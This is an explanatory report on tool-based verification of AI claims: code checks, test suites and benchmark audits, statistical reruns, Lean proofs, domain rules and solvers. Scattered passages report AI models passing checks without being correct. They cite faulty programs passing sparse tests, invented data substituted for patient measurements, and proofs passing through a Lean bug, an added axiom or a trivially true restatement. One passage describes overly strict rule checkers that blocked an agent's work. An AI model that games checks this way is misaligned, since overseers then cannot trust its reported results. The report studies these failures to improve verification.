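| CoSineVerifier-Tool-4B | 96.6 | 91.9 | 89.7 |
| OpenAI's o3, no tools | 96.1 | 88.7 | 87.5 |
| CoSineVerifier-4B, no tools | 95.7 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the starting model | 94.7 | 84.1 | 82.4 |

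The figures are percentages of correct verdicts. The small model with tools did better than o3, a much larger model from 2025, and the gap was widest on the harder sets. The comparison with CoSineVerifier-4B, the version without tools, suggests that the tools account for much of this advantage. However, the two versions also differ in other ways, because CoSineVerifier-4B gives a one-word verdict without reasoning and learned from different examples. Feng and colleagues also used the verifier to reward another model during training, which a later section covers.

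One example problem is to find how long a block takes to slide down a movable wedge. The model's answer was 8√(5 + 2.5√3)/5 seconds, and the reference answer was √(1604(2 + √3)/505) seconds. These expressions are hard to compare by eye, but evaluating them in Python gives 4.89 and 3.44 seconds, so the model's answer is wrong.

The same example shows why the permitted difference matters. The model made its biggest mistake in the last line, when it simplified its formula. The line before gives 3.456 seconds, within 0.4% of the reference. The model had already made an error by then, because it ignored how the wedge's motion affects the block, but the effect is small because the wedge is a hundred times heavier. A verifier that permitted a 1% difference would have accepted 3.456 seconds.

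In another example, the model had to give an RNA sequence that folds into a given structure. CoSineVerifier compared the model's sequence with the reference letter by letter and marked the answer incorrect because the two differed. But many sequences can fold into the same structure, so the mismatch does not show that the answer was wrong. To check the answer, the verifier would have needed a program that predicts how the model's sequence folds.

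### A correct calculation of the wrong quantity

Code can also confirm a claim by calculating something the claim does not mean. Suppose a company has five employees with salaries of 30, 30, 30, 30 and 130 thousand, and a model writes that "the typical salary is 50 thousand". A verifier might translate "typical" as the mean:

(30 + 30 + 30 + 30 + 130) / 5 = 250 / 5 = 50

The result matches the claim, so the verifier marks the claim as supported. But four of the five employees earn 30 thousand, and nobody earns 50 thousand. The median, the middle value when the salaries are in order, is also 30 thousand. A reader who takes "typical" to mean what most employees earn would be misled, even though the program has no bug.

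Running the program again would return 50, and so would a second program written from the same interpretation. The verifier can guard against the mistake by reporting what it calculated. The statement "The mean salary is 50 thousand" is true, and a reader can see that it differs from the original claim.

### Testing a program

When a model writes a program, the implied claim is that the program does what the user asked. The verifier runs the program on chosen inputs and compares each output with the expected one. A failed test reveals a fault in the program if the test is correct. Passing every test doesn't rule out faults on inputs that weren't tried.

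Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* how much a small set of tests can miss. HumanEval, then a standard benchmark, has 164 programming tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. One task asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then turned them into a set, a Python structure that does not keep order. The output happened to be in order for all of HumanEval's tests, so the program passed.

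The researchers had ChatGPT write about 30 new inputs per task, then altered them automatically to produce an average of 764.1 tests per task. They compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so about 20 of the 145 programs that had passed the original tests were faulty. Current models write far better code, but passing a few simple tests is still weak evidence that a program is correct.

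The arithmetic of testing looks reassuring at first. Suppose a faulty program fails each test with probability 0.02, and the tests are independent. It then passes n tests with probability 0.98ⁿ:

- 50 tests: 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36
- 150 tests: 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

Real tests are not independent, because the same person or program usually writes them all and misses the same cases each time. Suppose a program fails only on an empty list, and only 2% of test writers ever include one in their tests. The faulty program then has at least a 98% chance of passing, whether there are 50 tests or 150.

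Liu and colleagues found that most of their tests caught few errors that other tests missed. They picked about 16 tests per task that together caught every wrong program written by the models in the study other than GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 78.0% with these tests and 76.2% with all 764.

They also tried choosing tests by branch coverage, the share of a program's alternative paths that the tests run. About 11 tests per task covered the same paths as the full set, but GPT-4 still scored 86.0%, so most of its faulty programs passed. A test can run a faulty line with an input that still gives the right result. Choosing tests that catch small errors planted in the reference solution worked somewhat better, lowering the score to 82.9%.

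### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject correct programs. Liu and colleagues found defects in the reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval's tasks. One solution was meant to recognise valid dates, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject 31 December 1999. None of the original tests included such a date. If someone had used that solution to generate the expected outputs for new tests, a correct program would have failed.

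Newer benchmarks use real software projects, with tests from the developers who fixed each bug. In SWE-bench Verified, a model reads a description of the bug and changes the code without seeing the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems with the tests or the description in 59.4% of the tasks.

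In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a fix to match details of the developers' own solution. For example, one bug report was a request for a diagram tool to show Python type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers had added in their fix but which was not mentioned in the report. Any fix without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the task description. One task description covered a single missing root in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three separate problems.

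The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests. If the tests for the other tasks are sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, have faulty tests. Even so, a verifier that treated these tests as final would have rejected many correct programs.

A model may still pass such a test if the developers' fix was in its training data. One task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it partly from memory, since its reasoning included the fact that the software's developers had added a parameter of that name around that time.

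In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Human reviewers marked 249 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while a process led by AI agents marked 200. In 9.4% of the tasks, the problem reviewers named most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agent-led process put that share at 4.1%.

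The best models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, such a model must pass broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. The score therefore cannot simply be an underestimate caused by overly strict tests.

### Rerunning an analysis on the original data

Some claims describe a pattern in data, such as "patients with this type of tumour are older". A verifier with access to the data can check such a claim by running the analysis itself. *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes a system that does this for claims about heart and brain scans. Language models acting as lead investigator, imaging specialist and statistician plan the analysis. An image program outlines the organ or tumour in each scan. The statistician model then writes and runs Python code that measures the outlines and does a statistical test.

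A fixed rule turns the test's result into a label using the p-value and the study's power. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Power is the probability that a study of this size would detect the smallest effect worth caring about.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supported | p below 0.05, with the effect in the claimed direction |
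| Refuted | p below 0.05 with the effect in the opposite direction, or p of 0.05 or more with power of at least 0.80 |
| Underpowered | p of 0.05 or more with power below 0.80 |
| Invalid | The data cannot test the claim, or the analysis failed |

"Underpowered" is a statistical form of "not enough information". One claim compared 13 patients who had a certain genetic change with 86 who did not. The test found no significant difference, but its power was only 0.38, so it would probably have missed a real difference. A verifier limited to "supported" and "refuted" would have rejected the claim on almost no evidence. Even the "refuted" label leaves some doubt, since a study with a power of 0.80 misses one in five effects of the size it was designed to find.

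The researchers tested VERITAS on 64 claims, running it ten times on each and taking the majority verdict. The accuracy figures cover the 59 claims that the data could test. VERITAS gave the right verdict on 81.4% of these with GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini, and on 71.2% with open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 alone was right on 55.9% when given summary statistics for each group and no code, and on 69.5% when it could write one program to analyse a table of measurements for each patient. Part of that gain may come from the more detailed data, because group summaries are not enough for some of the analyses.

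The system completed 87.5% of its runs with the GPT-5 models, and the accuracy figures exclude runs that gave no verdict.

A correct verdict also does not show that the analysis behind it was sound. On the five most complex claims, up to 92% of the single-model systems' verdicts were correct, but none of their runs produced statistics that led to the right label. The models had in effect guessed, perhaps from medical knowledge. VERITAS produced the right label for these claims in only 16% of runs with the GPT-5 models and 30% with the open models.

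Code can give a statistical result without analysing the real data. Stoffl and colleagues scanned the programs and found invented data in place of the patients' measurements in 10.9% of those from VERITAS with the open models and 3.6% of those with the GPT-5 models. The scan also flagged 15.0% of the GPT-5 programs for a number typed in by hand. The paper describes this number in one place as the p-value, which would make the result worthless, and in another as the significance threshold, which would be normal practice. Either way, a verifier should check that a program read the right data before accepting its output.

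A sound rerun shows only that these data support the claim under this method, not that the pattern holds for other patients or that one thing caused the other. The VERITAS benchmark contains no causal claims. The result also depends on the image program's outlines, which the statistical test treats as exact.

### Checking a formal proof

A formal proof is written in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. The most common one in AI research is Lean. A small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, checks that the proof establishes a given formal statement. This is much stronger than testing, because a proof that a sorting program always returns a sorted list covers even the inputs no tester would think of.

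The kernel works only with the formal statement, however. Someone, often a language model, has to translate the original claim into Lean, and the kernel cannot tell whether the translation has the same meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of a standard theorem, that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its end points.) Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements:

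- The first is faithful. It says that a non-empty compact set contains a point x where the function is at least as large as at every other point.
- The second leaves out "non-empty". It is false, because an empty set contains no such point.
- The third reverses the order of the conditions. For every point y, it requires some point x where the function is at least as large as at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself.

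The false version does little harm in a check, because nobody can prove it. The trivial version is more dangerous because a model could prove it in one line, the kernel would correctly accept the proof, and the verifier would report that the theorem about maximums had passed.

Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. For natural numbers, which cannot be negative, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. It also defines 2/0 as 0, so that division always returns a value. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for such faults in five sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the programs proved that something was wrong, for example by finding numbers that made the statement false. These counts are not error rates, because the variants repeat many of the same problems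 and some of the other warnings are false alarms.

Some of the faulty statements had assumptions that contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a proof of such a statement is valid but gives no information about the original problem.

A verifier must also confirm that the kernel checked the proof. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success without a complete proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of the proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. A proof can also pass by adding its desired conclusion as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The researchers recommend using a corrected version of Lean and printing the list of axioms that each proof depends on, and a program can do both checks.

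Checking the meaning of the statement is harder, and it matters more now that AI systems produce new mathematics with Lean proofs attached. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a result from OpenAI whose written version requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles. The Lean version omits that requirement, as OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation. The Lean proof is still correct, but a reader who wants to rely on the written result has to work out whether it follows from the statement the kernel checked.

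Sometimes the difference is hidden in a definition. One theorem in the benchmark concerns a sequence of random amounts that must each average zero given everything known beforehand. An early Lean version also required each amount to be known beforehand. A known amount that averages zero can only be zero, so the theorem applied only to sequences of zeros. The developers later corrected the definition.

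Qiu and colleagues collected 197 such pairs of written claims and Lean statements from 18 projects and asked six language models whether the two matched. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right on 82.7% of the pairs, compared with 56% for answering "no match" every time. Its true accuracy may differ somewhat, because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, proposed the reference labels and a person reviewed only the cases where its label was uncertain.

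The check therefore still relies on a language model's judgment unless a person reads the statement, and that person does not have to read the whole proof. Qiu and colleagues cite a project on Brownian motion, the mathematics of random movement, whose main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results. With a program that traces these dependencies, a reviewer needs to read only 14 of them for meaning.

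The same method can check single steps of an ordinary written proof. *FaithSieve* (2026) translates these steps into Lean and treats a successful check as strong evidence only if the Lean statement concerns the same step as the written proof and has the same meaning.

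## How do domain-knowledge rules reject implausible answers?

A program can confirm that 4.2 million megawatt-hours is 31% more than 3.2 million, but a rule about power plants shows that the larger figure cannot be right. A 400-megawatt plant generates at most 400 megawatt-hours in an hour. The leap year 2024 had 366 × 24 = 8,784 hours, so the plant's limit for that year was

400 × 8,784 = 3,513,600 megawatt-hours,

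or 3.51 million. The claimed output is about 20% above that limit. The 31% rise is impossible too, because output could have grown by at most 10% from the 3.2 million of 2023.

The verifier used the plant's capacity and one multiplication to find this error, without a record of the plant's output. But the rule shows only that the capacity and the output cannot both be right. If the plant's real capacity were 500 megawatts, its limit would be 4.39 million megawatt-hours and the output figure could be true. The verifier should therefore look up the capacity before it marks the output as refuted.

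### Hard rules and soft rules

A *hard rule* is a condition that no true answer can break. A *soft rule* is a condition that true answers seldom break.

| Rule | Kind | A claim that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Units must suit the quantity | Hard | The plant generated 400 megawatts of energy in 2024 |
| Absolute temperature cannot be negative | Hard | The gas cooled to −200 kelvin |
| Conservation of energy | Hard | The engine delivers more energy than its fuel contains |
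| Assets equal liabilities plus equity | Hard | Assets are 90 million, liabilities 50 million and equity 30 million |
| Dates must be in order | Hard | The court heard the appeal before the trial |
| Typical range | Soft | A healthy adult has a resting pulse of 38 |
| Base rate | Soft | A patient with a headache has a disease that affects one person in a million |

The claims about the pulse and the disease may well be true, because some endurance athletes have a pulse that low and some people do have rare diseases.

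A figure can pass a hard rule and still break a soft one. The plant's 3.2 million megawatt-hours in 2023 is 91% of what it could have generated at full power all year. That share is normal for a nuclear plant, but a gas plant that runs mainly when demand is high would seldom come close to it. A verifier can use a much narrower range if it has the plant's type than if it has only the capacity.

A rule can seem as safe as the one about temperature and still have exceptions. On 20 April 2020, for example, the main US contract for crude oil closed below minus $37 a barrel because traders were running out of places to store the oil. A verifier with the rule "a price cannot be negative" would have rejected a correct report of that price.

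### The GRIM test

One hard rule checks whether an average of whole-number scores is possible, using only the average and the sample size. Suppose a model writes that 25 customers rated a product in whole numbers from 1 to 7 and gave it an average of 3.47. The scores must add up to a whole number, so their average must be a multiple of 1/25, or 0.04. A sum of 86 gives 3.44 and a sum of 87 gives 3.48, so an average of 3.47 is impossible and the rule rejects it.

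Nick Brown and James Heathers devised this check for published psychology papers and called it GRIM, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". *Tools of the data detective* gives an example in which 25 people rate their mood from 1 to 7 and the reported average is 6.98, although the nearest possible averages are 6.96 and 7.00. Such an error usually comes from carelessness and rarely from fraud, but the test cannot distinguish the two.

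The test works only for small samples. *Statistical heartburn*, which applied it to four articles from a food-research laboratory at Cornell University, explains that an average with two decimals can fail only if the sample is smaller than 100. With 100 or more scores, the possible averages are so close together that any two-decimal figure could be correct. The test must also allow for different rounding methods. One point among eight people gives an average of 0.125, which some programs round to 0.12 and others to 0.13, so the check of the Cornell articles accepted both.

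GRIM is a hard rule only if the verifier has the correct count of the scores in the average. If each of the 25 customers answered four questions, the average covers 100 scores, and 347/100 is exactly 3.47. If six customers skipped the question, the average covers 19 scores, and 66/19 also rounds to 3.47. The arithmetic rule holds in both cases, but a verifier that uses 25 as the count would wrongly reject 3.47.

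### Rules in program code

The most predictable way to apply a rule is to write it as code. *Infinite Problem Generator* (Sharan, Hebbale and Kumar, 2026) describes a system that does this while it writes physics exercises. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turns a textbook problem into new ones and writes a Python solution for each. The system accepts a problem only if the program runs, gives a finite number, and meets basic conditions on sign and size, such as a time greater than zero. Each variable also has a permitted range. If a problem fails, the system returns the error to the model, which tries again.

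The system produced 1,335 problems from 165 originals, and all but two (99.85%) passed verification. Passing means only that a problem's program gave a finite number, so the rate doesn't measure how many problems make physical sense. A high rate is also expected, since the system retries failures until they pass. Each accepted problem took between 22 and 122 model calls.

Sharan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules could accept a car accelerating at 20g, which would go from rest to 100 kilometres an hour in about a seventh of a second. The acceleration is positive and finite, so it passes the rules about signs, and one of the filters for unrealistic values rejects only distances above 10¹⁵, which in metres is about a tenth of a light year. The rules also miss errors of meaning. A separate model flagged about 15% of the solutions to problems that needed four or more formulas because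 they calculated correct intermediate values but never reached the quantity the problem asked for.

One of the ranges is too narrow. The system limits the coefficient of friction to between 0 and 1, and its list of errors treats a value above 1 as physically impossible. However, the coefficient for rubber on a dry surface can exceed 1. The limit does little harm in a system that invents exercises, because it only makes them less varied, but a verifier with the same limit would reject correct answers about racing tyres.

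Code can also check whether an answer follows the conventions of its field. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 334 university-level science problems, each with one or more requirements, such as stating the units or checking a formula at its limits. Programs check whatever they can, including whether two numbers match within a tolerance and whether the required units appear. If no program can reliably check a requirement, two language models judge it, and the answer passes only if both agree.

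The strongest models gave the right answer to more than 80% of the problems, but on problems with several requirements, the best model met all of them only 29.6% of the time. Most of the gap comes from missing statements, not from wrong science. An answer can match the reference number exactly and still fail because it leaves out the units or assumptions. A verifier must therefore distinguish a claim that breaks a law of physics from one that doesn't show its work, and mark only the first as refuted.

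### Rules in a checklist for a model

Many rules are easy to state in English but hard to program. To check that mass is conserved, for example, the verifier must find every flow into and out of a system, and these may be spread over two pages of text and a diagram. The alternative is to give a language model a list of rules and ask it whether the answer breaks any of them.

Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, used such a list to grade solutions to 696 engineering problems by vision-language models, which read both images and text. Their "physical sanity" prompt has three groups of rules:

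- **Signs and limits:** mass, density and absolute temperature must be positive, and no heat engine may exceed the theoretical maximum efficiency.
- **Magnitudes:** speeds must stay below the speed of light, and stresses should not be absurdly far above the strength of the material.
- **Conservation laws:** mass, energy and momentum must be conserved.

The list mixes hard rules with soft ones. No engine can exceed the efficiency limit, but a stress above the material's strength may be a correct result that means the part will break. The judge has to interpret "absurdly" itself. It also sees the reference solution, so it may detect an error by comparing the answer with that solution rather than by applying the rules.

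A solution that fails the sanity check loses only 10% of its final score. A solution worth 8 out of 10 that violates conservation of energy would drop to 7.2, although it may lose more when the final answer is graded. Padding can lower the score by up to 50%. These weights may suit an exam that gives partial credit, but a verifier has to decide whether to accept an answer, and it should reject any answer that breaks even one hard rule.

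Wasiq and colleagues did not test the sanity check alone, so their experiment does not show how much it contributes. When they removed it together with the checks for padding and missing parts, the average score of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 2.87 to 4.75 out of 10. They attribute the rise to padding and missing parts.

Two judges can also apply the same rule differently. Su and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 passed 68.7% of a set of answers while Gemini 3 Flash passed 88.0%, partly because they used different tolerances for numerical error. After exact thresholds were added to the prompt, the rates were 79.1% and 81.4%, though similar rates do not prove that the judges passed the same answers or the right ones.

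### Rules translated into logic

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of statements can all be true together. In the plant example, the verifier would give it the plant's capacity (400 megawatts), the length of the year (8,784 hours), the output (4.2 million megawatt-hours) and the rule that output cannot exceed capacity times hours. The solver would report a contradiction. Sharan and colleagues suggest using the solver Z3 to enforce the conservation laws that their simple range checks miss.

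Solvers are also useful for written policies, which often consist of many conditions that interact. The verifier can test an answer in two steps:

1. It combines the policy with the answer. If the solver finds a contradiction, the answer is refuted.
2. Otherwise, it combines the policy with the opposite of the answer. If that gives a contradiction, the answer must be true under the policy, so it is supported.

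If neither test gives a contradiction, the policy does not settle the matter and the verdict is "not enough information".

The policy and the answer must first be translated into a language the solver can read, such as SMT-LIB. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) aims to improve this translation for chatbots that must follow a policy. A language model reads policy documents, writes questions and answers about them, and translates each pair into SMT-LIB. The result is a data set of English texts paired with their SMT-LIB translations.

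A small error in translating a rule can reverse the result of the check. Suppose a company allows only employees with at least 12 months' service to take paid parental leave, but its chatbot tells someone with eight months' service that they may take it. The correct translation, "if a person may take leave, they have at least 12 months' service", contradicts the chatbot's answer. If the rule is mistakenly reversed to "if a person has at least 12 months' service, they may take leave", it implies nothing about someone with eight months' service, so the solver finds no contradiction and the wrong answer passes the first test.

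*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025) shows how widely translations can vary. It prints four SMT-LIB versions of a question that compares Genghis Khan with Julius Caesar by number of relations. One version gives only minimum values of 1 and 0. Another sets the number to at least a million people for Khan and at most 500,000 for Caesar, and a third sets the numbers to 16 and 1. All four also include the premise that Khan's number is larger, so the solver can show only that this premise is consistent with the others, not that it is true.

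*interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which a strong language model turns each policy rule into a precise specification, then writes a checking program in Lean with a proof that the program matches the specification. The system does this once, before any answers arrive, and reuses the program for many checks. The proof can catch errors in the program, but it doesn't cover the step from the English policy to the specification. Formal proofs of mathematical claims have the same gap.

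*MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to compare two formal versions of the same procedure. One is a set of checks on an AI agent's actions, and the other is a model of what the procedure document allows. The solver searches for a sequence of actions that passes every check but violates the model, which suggests that the checks are too weak. It also searches for a sequence that the model allows but a check forbids, which suggests that the check is too strict. The search can uncover false accepts and false rejects before the checks go into use. It would miss an error that appears in both versions, because it finds only disagreements between them. It would also miss an error that shows up only in sequences of actions longer than the search covers.

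### Stating a rule is not the same as checking it

An easier approach is to put the rules into the prompt and trust the model to follow them while it writes. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) tested this in *What Should an LLM Know?* by having models choose software settings, such as those for a database that should be fast but use little memory. They used 49 data sets that list many combinations of settings with the measured performance of each.

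Every method could look up the performance of about 24 combinations. The language model, GPT-OSS-120B, received four of them and proposed four more, two it predicted would do well and two it predicted would do badly. A simple optimisation program then chose the other 16. The researchers ran each method 20 times on each data set and counted how often it was in the best group, meaning no other method was clearly better.

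| What the model did | Data sets in the best group, of 49 | Average distance from the ideal | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed settings from the examples | 36 | 0.196 | 0.03 cents |
| Analysed the trade-offs first | 36 | 0.197 | 0.07 cents |
| Also listed rules for good settings | 36 | 0.199 | 0.15 cents |
| Also checked each proposal against the rules and revised it | 44 | 0.186 | 0.54 cents |

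The distance runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Listing the rules did not help. Results improved when the model checked one proposal at a time against the rules and corrected any violation. Srinivasan and Menzies suggest that a model can state a sensible rule and still break it when it has to produce many numbers at once. Adding technical documents to the prompt did not help either, with 33 data sets in the best group.

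The study does not fully separate the effect of the rules from the effect of rechecking. The checking version made seven model calls, while the version that only listed rules made three. No version rechecked its proposals without rules, so some of the gain could have come from the rechecking alone. The model also wrote the rules and judged its own compliance with them, so the result reflects the model's self-consistency more than its agreement with outside knowledge.

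Srinivasan and Menzies also asked nine specialists to review 61 rules the model had written. The specialists accepted 47, changed eight, rejected one and were unsure about five. The rejected rule, for the database program PostgreSQL, advised leaving one protection against damaged data on after turning another off, which the specialist thought pointless. Two specialists reviewed the same rule about project costs, and one accepted it while the other thought it failed for small changes. Most of these rules are therefore soft, meaning they can have exceptions.

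On the eight data sets in this part of the study, the model that checked its own proposals was in the best group five times. A model given the specialists' rules was in it seven times, even though it did not check each proposal separately, so reviewing the rules may partly substitute for checking the answers. But a small optimisation program that used no language model was also in the best group seven times, and eight data sets are too few to rank the methods.

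### How often is a rejection right?

A rule's value depends on how many wrong answers it meets. Let *p* be the share of answers that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong answers that the rule catches, and *f* the share of right answers that it rejects, which is its false-reject rate. The rule correctly rejects a share *pd* of all answers and wrongly rejects a share (1 − *p*)*f*. The probability that a rejection is correct is therefore

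*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The fewer errors a model makes, the less likely a given rule's rejections are to be correct. Suppose a rule catches 30% of wrong answers and rejects 1% of right ones. Among 1,000 answers from a weak model, of which 200 are wrong, it rejects 60 wrong answers and 8 right ones, so 88% of its rejections are correct. Among 1,000 answers from a strong model, of which 20 are wrong, it rejects 6 wrong answers and about 10 right ones, so only 38% of its rejections are correct. If the verifier deletes whatever the rule rejects, it will delete more of the strong model's right answers than wrong ones.

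A rejection is more likely right than wrong only if *d*/*f* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. The rule must be more than 4 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one when a fifth of the answers are wrong, and more than 49 times as likely when one in fifty is wrong. The rule in the example is 30 times as likely, so it falls short of the second threshold. Rules that worked well on older models need retesting when a better model replaces them.

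For a truly hard rule, *f* is zero, so every rejection is correct whatever the value of *p*. In practice, *f* is a little above zero because the verifier sometimes misreads a unit or mistakes one generator's capacity for the whole plant's. The table compares the rule in the example with a hard rule that wrongly rejects one right answer in a thousand, and with StatCheck, a real automatic check.

| Rule | *d* | *f* | Rejections that are correct if 20% of answers are wrong | If 2% are wrong |
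|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft rule in the example | 0.30 | 0.01 | 88% | 38% |
| Hard rule with rare misreadings | 0.30 | 0.001 | 99% | 86% |
| StatCheck | 0.83 | 0.04 | 84% | 30% |

StatCheck recalculates the p-values in research papers from the other statistics reported with them. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, validation studies found that it catches more than 83% of errors and clears more than 96% of correct results. The table uses 83% and 96%, so StatCheck may perform somewhat better than it shows. StatCheck catches far more errors than the invented soft rule, but it also rejects more correct results, which makes its flags less reliable than the soft rule's when errors are rare.

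False rejects add up when a verifier uses many rules. If ten independent rules each reject 1% of right answers, together they reject 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%, of them. When 2% of all answers are wrong, only about 16% of the rejected answers would be wrong, even if the ten rules together caught 90% of the wrong answers.

### Why passing a rule confirms little

The plant rule excludes any output above 3.51 million megawatt-hours. If the true figure for 2024 is 3.3 million, the rule also accepts 3.4 million, 2 million and 50,000, so it cannot identify the correct one.

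Passing the rule from the example makes an answer only slightly more likely to be right. Of the weak model's 1,000 answers, 792 right ones and 140 wrong ones pass, so 85% of the passing answers are right, compared with 80% of all its answers. For the strong model, the figure rises from 98% to 98.6%.

Passing GRIM is weaker evidence when the sample is larger. For 25 scores, one in four two-decimal numbers is a possible average, so an average invented at random has a 25% chance of passing. For 80 scores, the chance is about 80%.

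Models' errors are also less random than this. A wrong figure is often close to the right one, an assumption CEDAR uses to discard query results far from the claimed number. Rules about size catch a confusion of millions with billions but usually miss a figure from the wrong year. A claim that passes these rules should therefore stay at "not enough information" until a data lookup or calculation supports it.

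### How soft rules reject true surprises

A soft rule's false-reject rate is an average, and its errors are not spread evenly. A rule that accepts a range covering 99% of true values rejects every true value in the remaining 1%. For example, a medical verifier that rejects any diagnosis that applies to fewer than one person in 100,000 would seldom be wrong across all patients, but it would reject every correct diagnosis of a disease that rare.

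The true answers that a range rule rejects may be the ones that matter most. People ask about a company because its profits have collapsed, or about a river because it has reached a record height. For such questions, the share of true answers outside the usual range is much higher than 1%, so the false-reject rate measured on ordinary questions is an underestimate. A range based on past data also becomes outdated when the world changes.

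Strict rules can also stop a system from doing anything useful. In *OntoAct*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on finding and repairing faults in simulated factories. An earlier system called NeSyC, which checks each action against rules learned from past records, made no mistaken repairs but no successful ones either. The researchers traced NeSyC's low scores in a separate survival game to learned conditions so restrictive that they blocked its planning and repeatedly left it waiting.

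### Reject hard violations and flag soft ones

A checker should reject a claim only when it breaks a hard rule, and should examine the claim more closely when it breaks a soft one.

| Result of the rule | What the verifier should do |
|---|---|
| The claim breaks a hard rule and the inputs are confirmed | Mark it as refuted |
| The claim breaks a hard rule but an input is uncertain | Look up the input and apply the rule again |
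| The claim breaks a soft rule | Flag it and search for evidence, or ask a person |
| An input is missing | Give no verdict from this rule |
| The claim passes | Go on to the other checks |

The weak rule in the earlier example becomes useful again if it flags answers for review instead of deleting them. It flags about 16 of the strong model's 1,000 answers, and 6 of those are wrong. That is more than a third, compared with one in fifty of all the answers. Deleting the flagged answers automatically would remove more right answers than wrong ones, but a person or a search tool can check 16 answers quickly.

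Lee and colleagues built a system that accounts for missing inputs. A language model proposes an action, and a rule checker marks each condition as met, violated or unknown. A violated condition blocks the action, but a missing reading alone does not. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the language model, the system repaired 83.3% of the faults in medium-sized factories, compared with 66.7% for the best competing system. The systems differ in many other ways, so how they handle missing readings may explain only part of the gap.

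Developers should also test each rule on answers they already know to be true or false, since a sensible rule may catch few errors. In *ConstraintChecker*, Do, Fang and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5-generation models that judged whether everyday statements were plausible. One rule required a person's reaction to be a state of mind. It would reject the claim that someone who prepares for a competition feels "PersonX win", because winning is an event. The rules could only change an accept to a reject, so each one could add false rejects. After a pilot study, the researchers dropped a rule against ambiguous statements and limited a rule about the order of events to the cases where it helped. The remaining rules raised F1 scores by 0.3 to 2.3 points.

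Medical researchers already use GRIM to flag results that may contain errors. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a review of experiments on a plant compound, applied the test to 11 studies that reported whole-number scores and found possible inconsistencies in seven. Some of these mismatches might have come from an animal missing from a group or an unusual way of rounding, rather than from an error in the data. The reviewers didn't reject the seven studies outright, but recalculated their results leaving them out, first one at a time and then all together. The overall estimates hardly changed.

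## Which claims can tools settle, and which can they not?

No simple tool could check the last claim in the sentence about the power plant, that output rose because maintenance had improved. Rules about what is possible do not help, since better maintenance can plausibly raise output. A verifier should identify such claims before it starts searching, or it will make tool calls that cannot settle them.

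Tools work best when someone has recorded the answer or the verifier can reproduce it. A lookup can settle a claim about a plant's output in 2023 because the operator measured and published the figure. A program can check a growth rate by recalculating it, because the inputs and the formula determine the answer. The verifier can check the claim "This function returns an empty list when it receives one" by running the function on an empty list.

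Other claims are harder, but most contain or suggest something that a tool can check.

| Kind of claim | Example | Why tools do poorly | A checkable rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Better maintenance raised the plant's output | Records do not show what output would have been without it | Days lost to breakdowns fell from 40 to 12 |
| Prediction | The plant will generate more next year | Nobody has measured next year's output | The operator forecasts a rise |
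| Counterfactual | With a second turbine, the plant would have made a profit | There is no record of something that did not happen | The plant lost 3 million last year |
| Value judgement | The plant is good for the region | People weigh jobs and pollution differently | The plant employs 300 local people |
| Private fact | The manager privately opposed the expansion | The verifier has no access to the evidence | The published minutes record her vote against it |
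| Non-existence | No plant of this type has had a fatal accident | One overlooked case would make it false | The regulator's register lists none for 1990 to 2025 |

### What a rewording leaves out

Every reworded claim in the table is weaker than the original. For example, fewer breakdowns are consistent with better maintenance having raised output, but they are also consistent with high demand having raised it. The verifier should therefore give its verdict on the reworded claim and leave the original at "not enough information".

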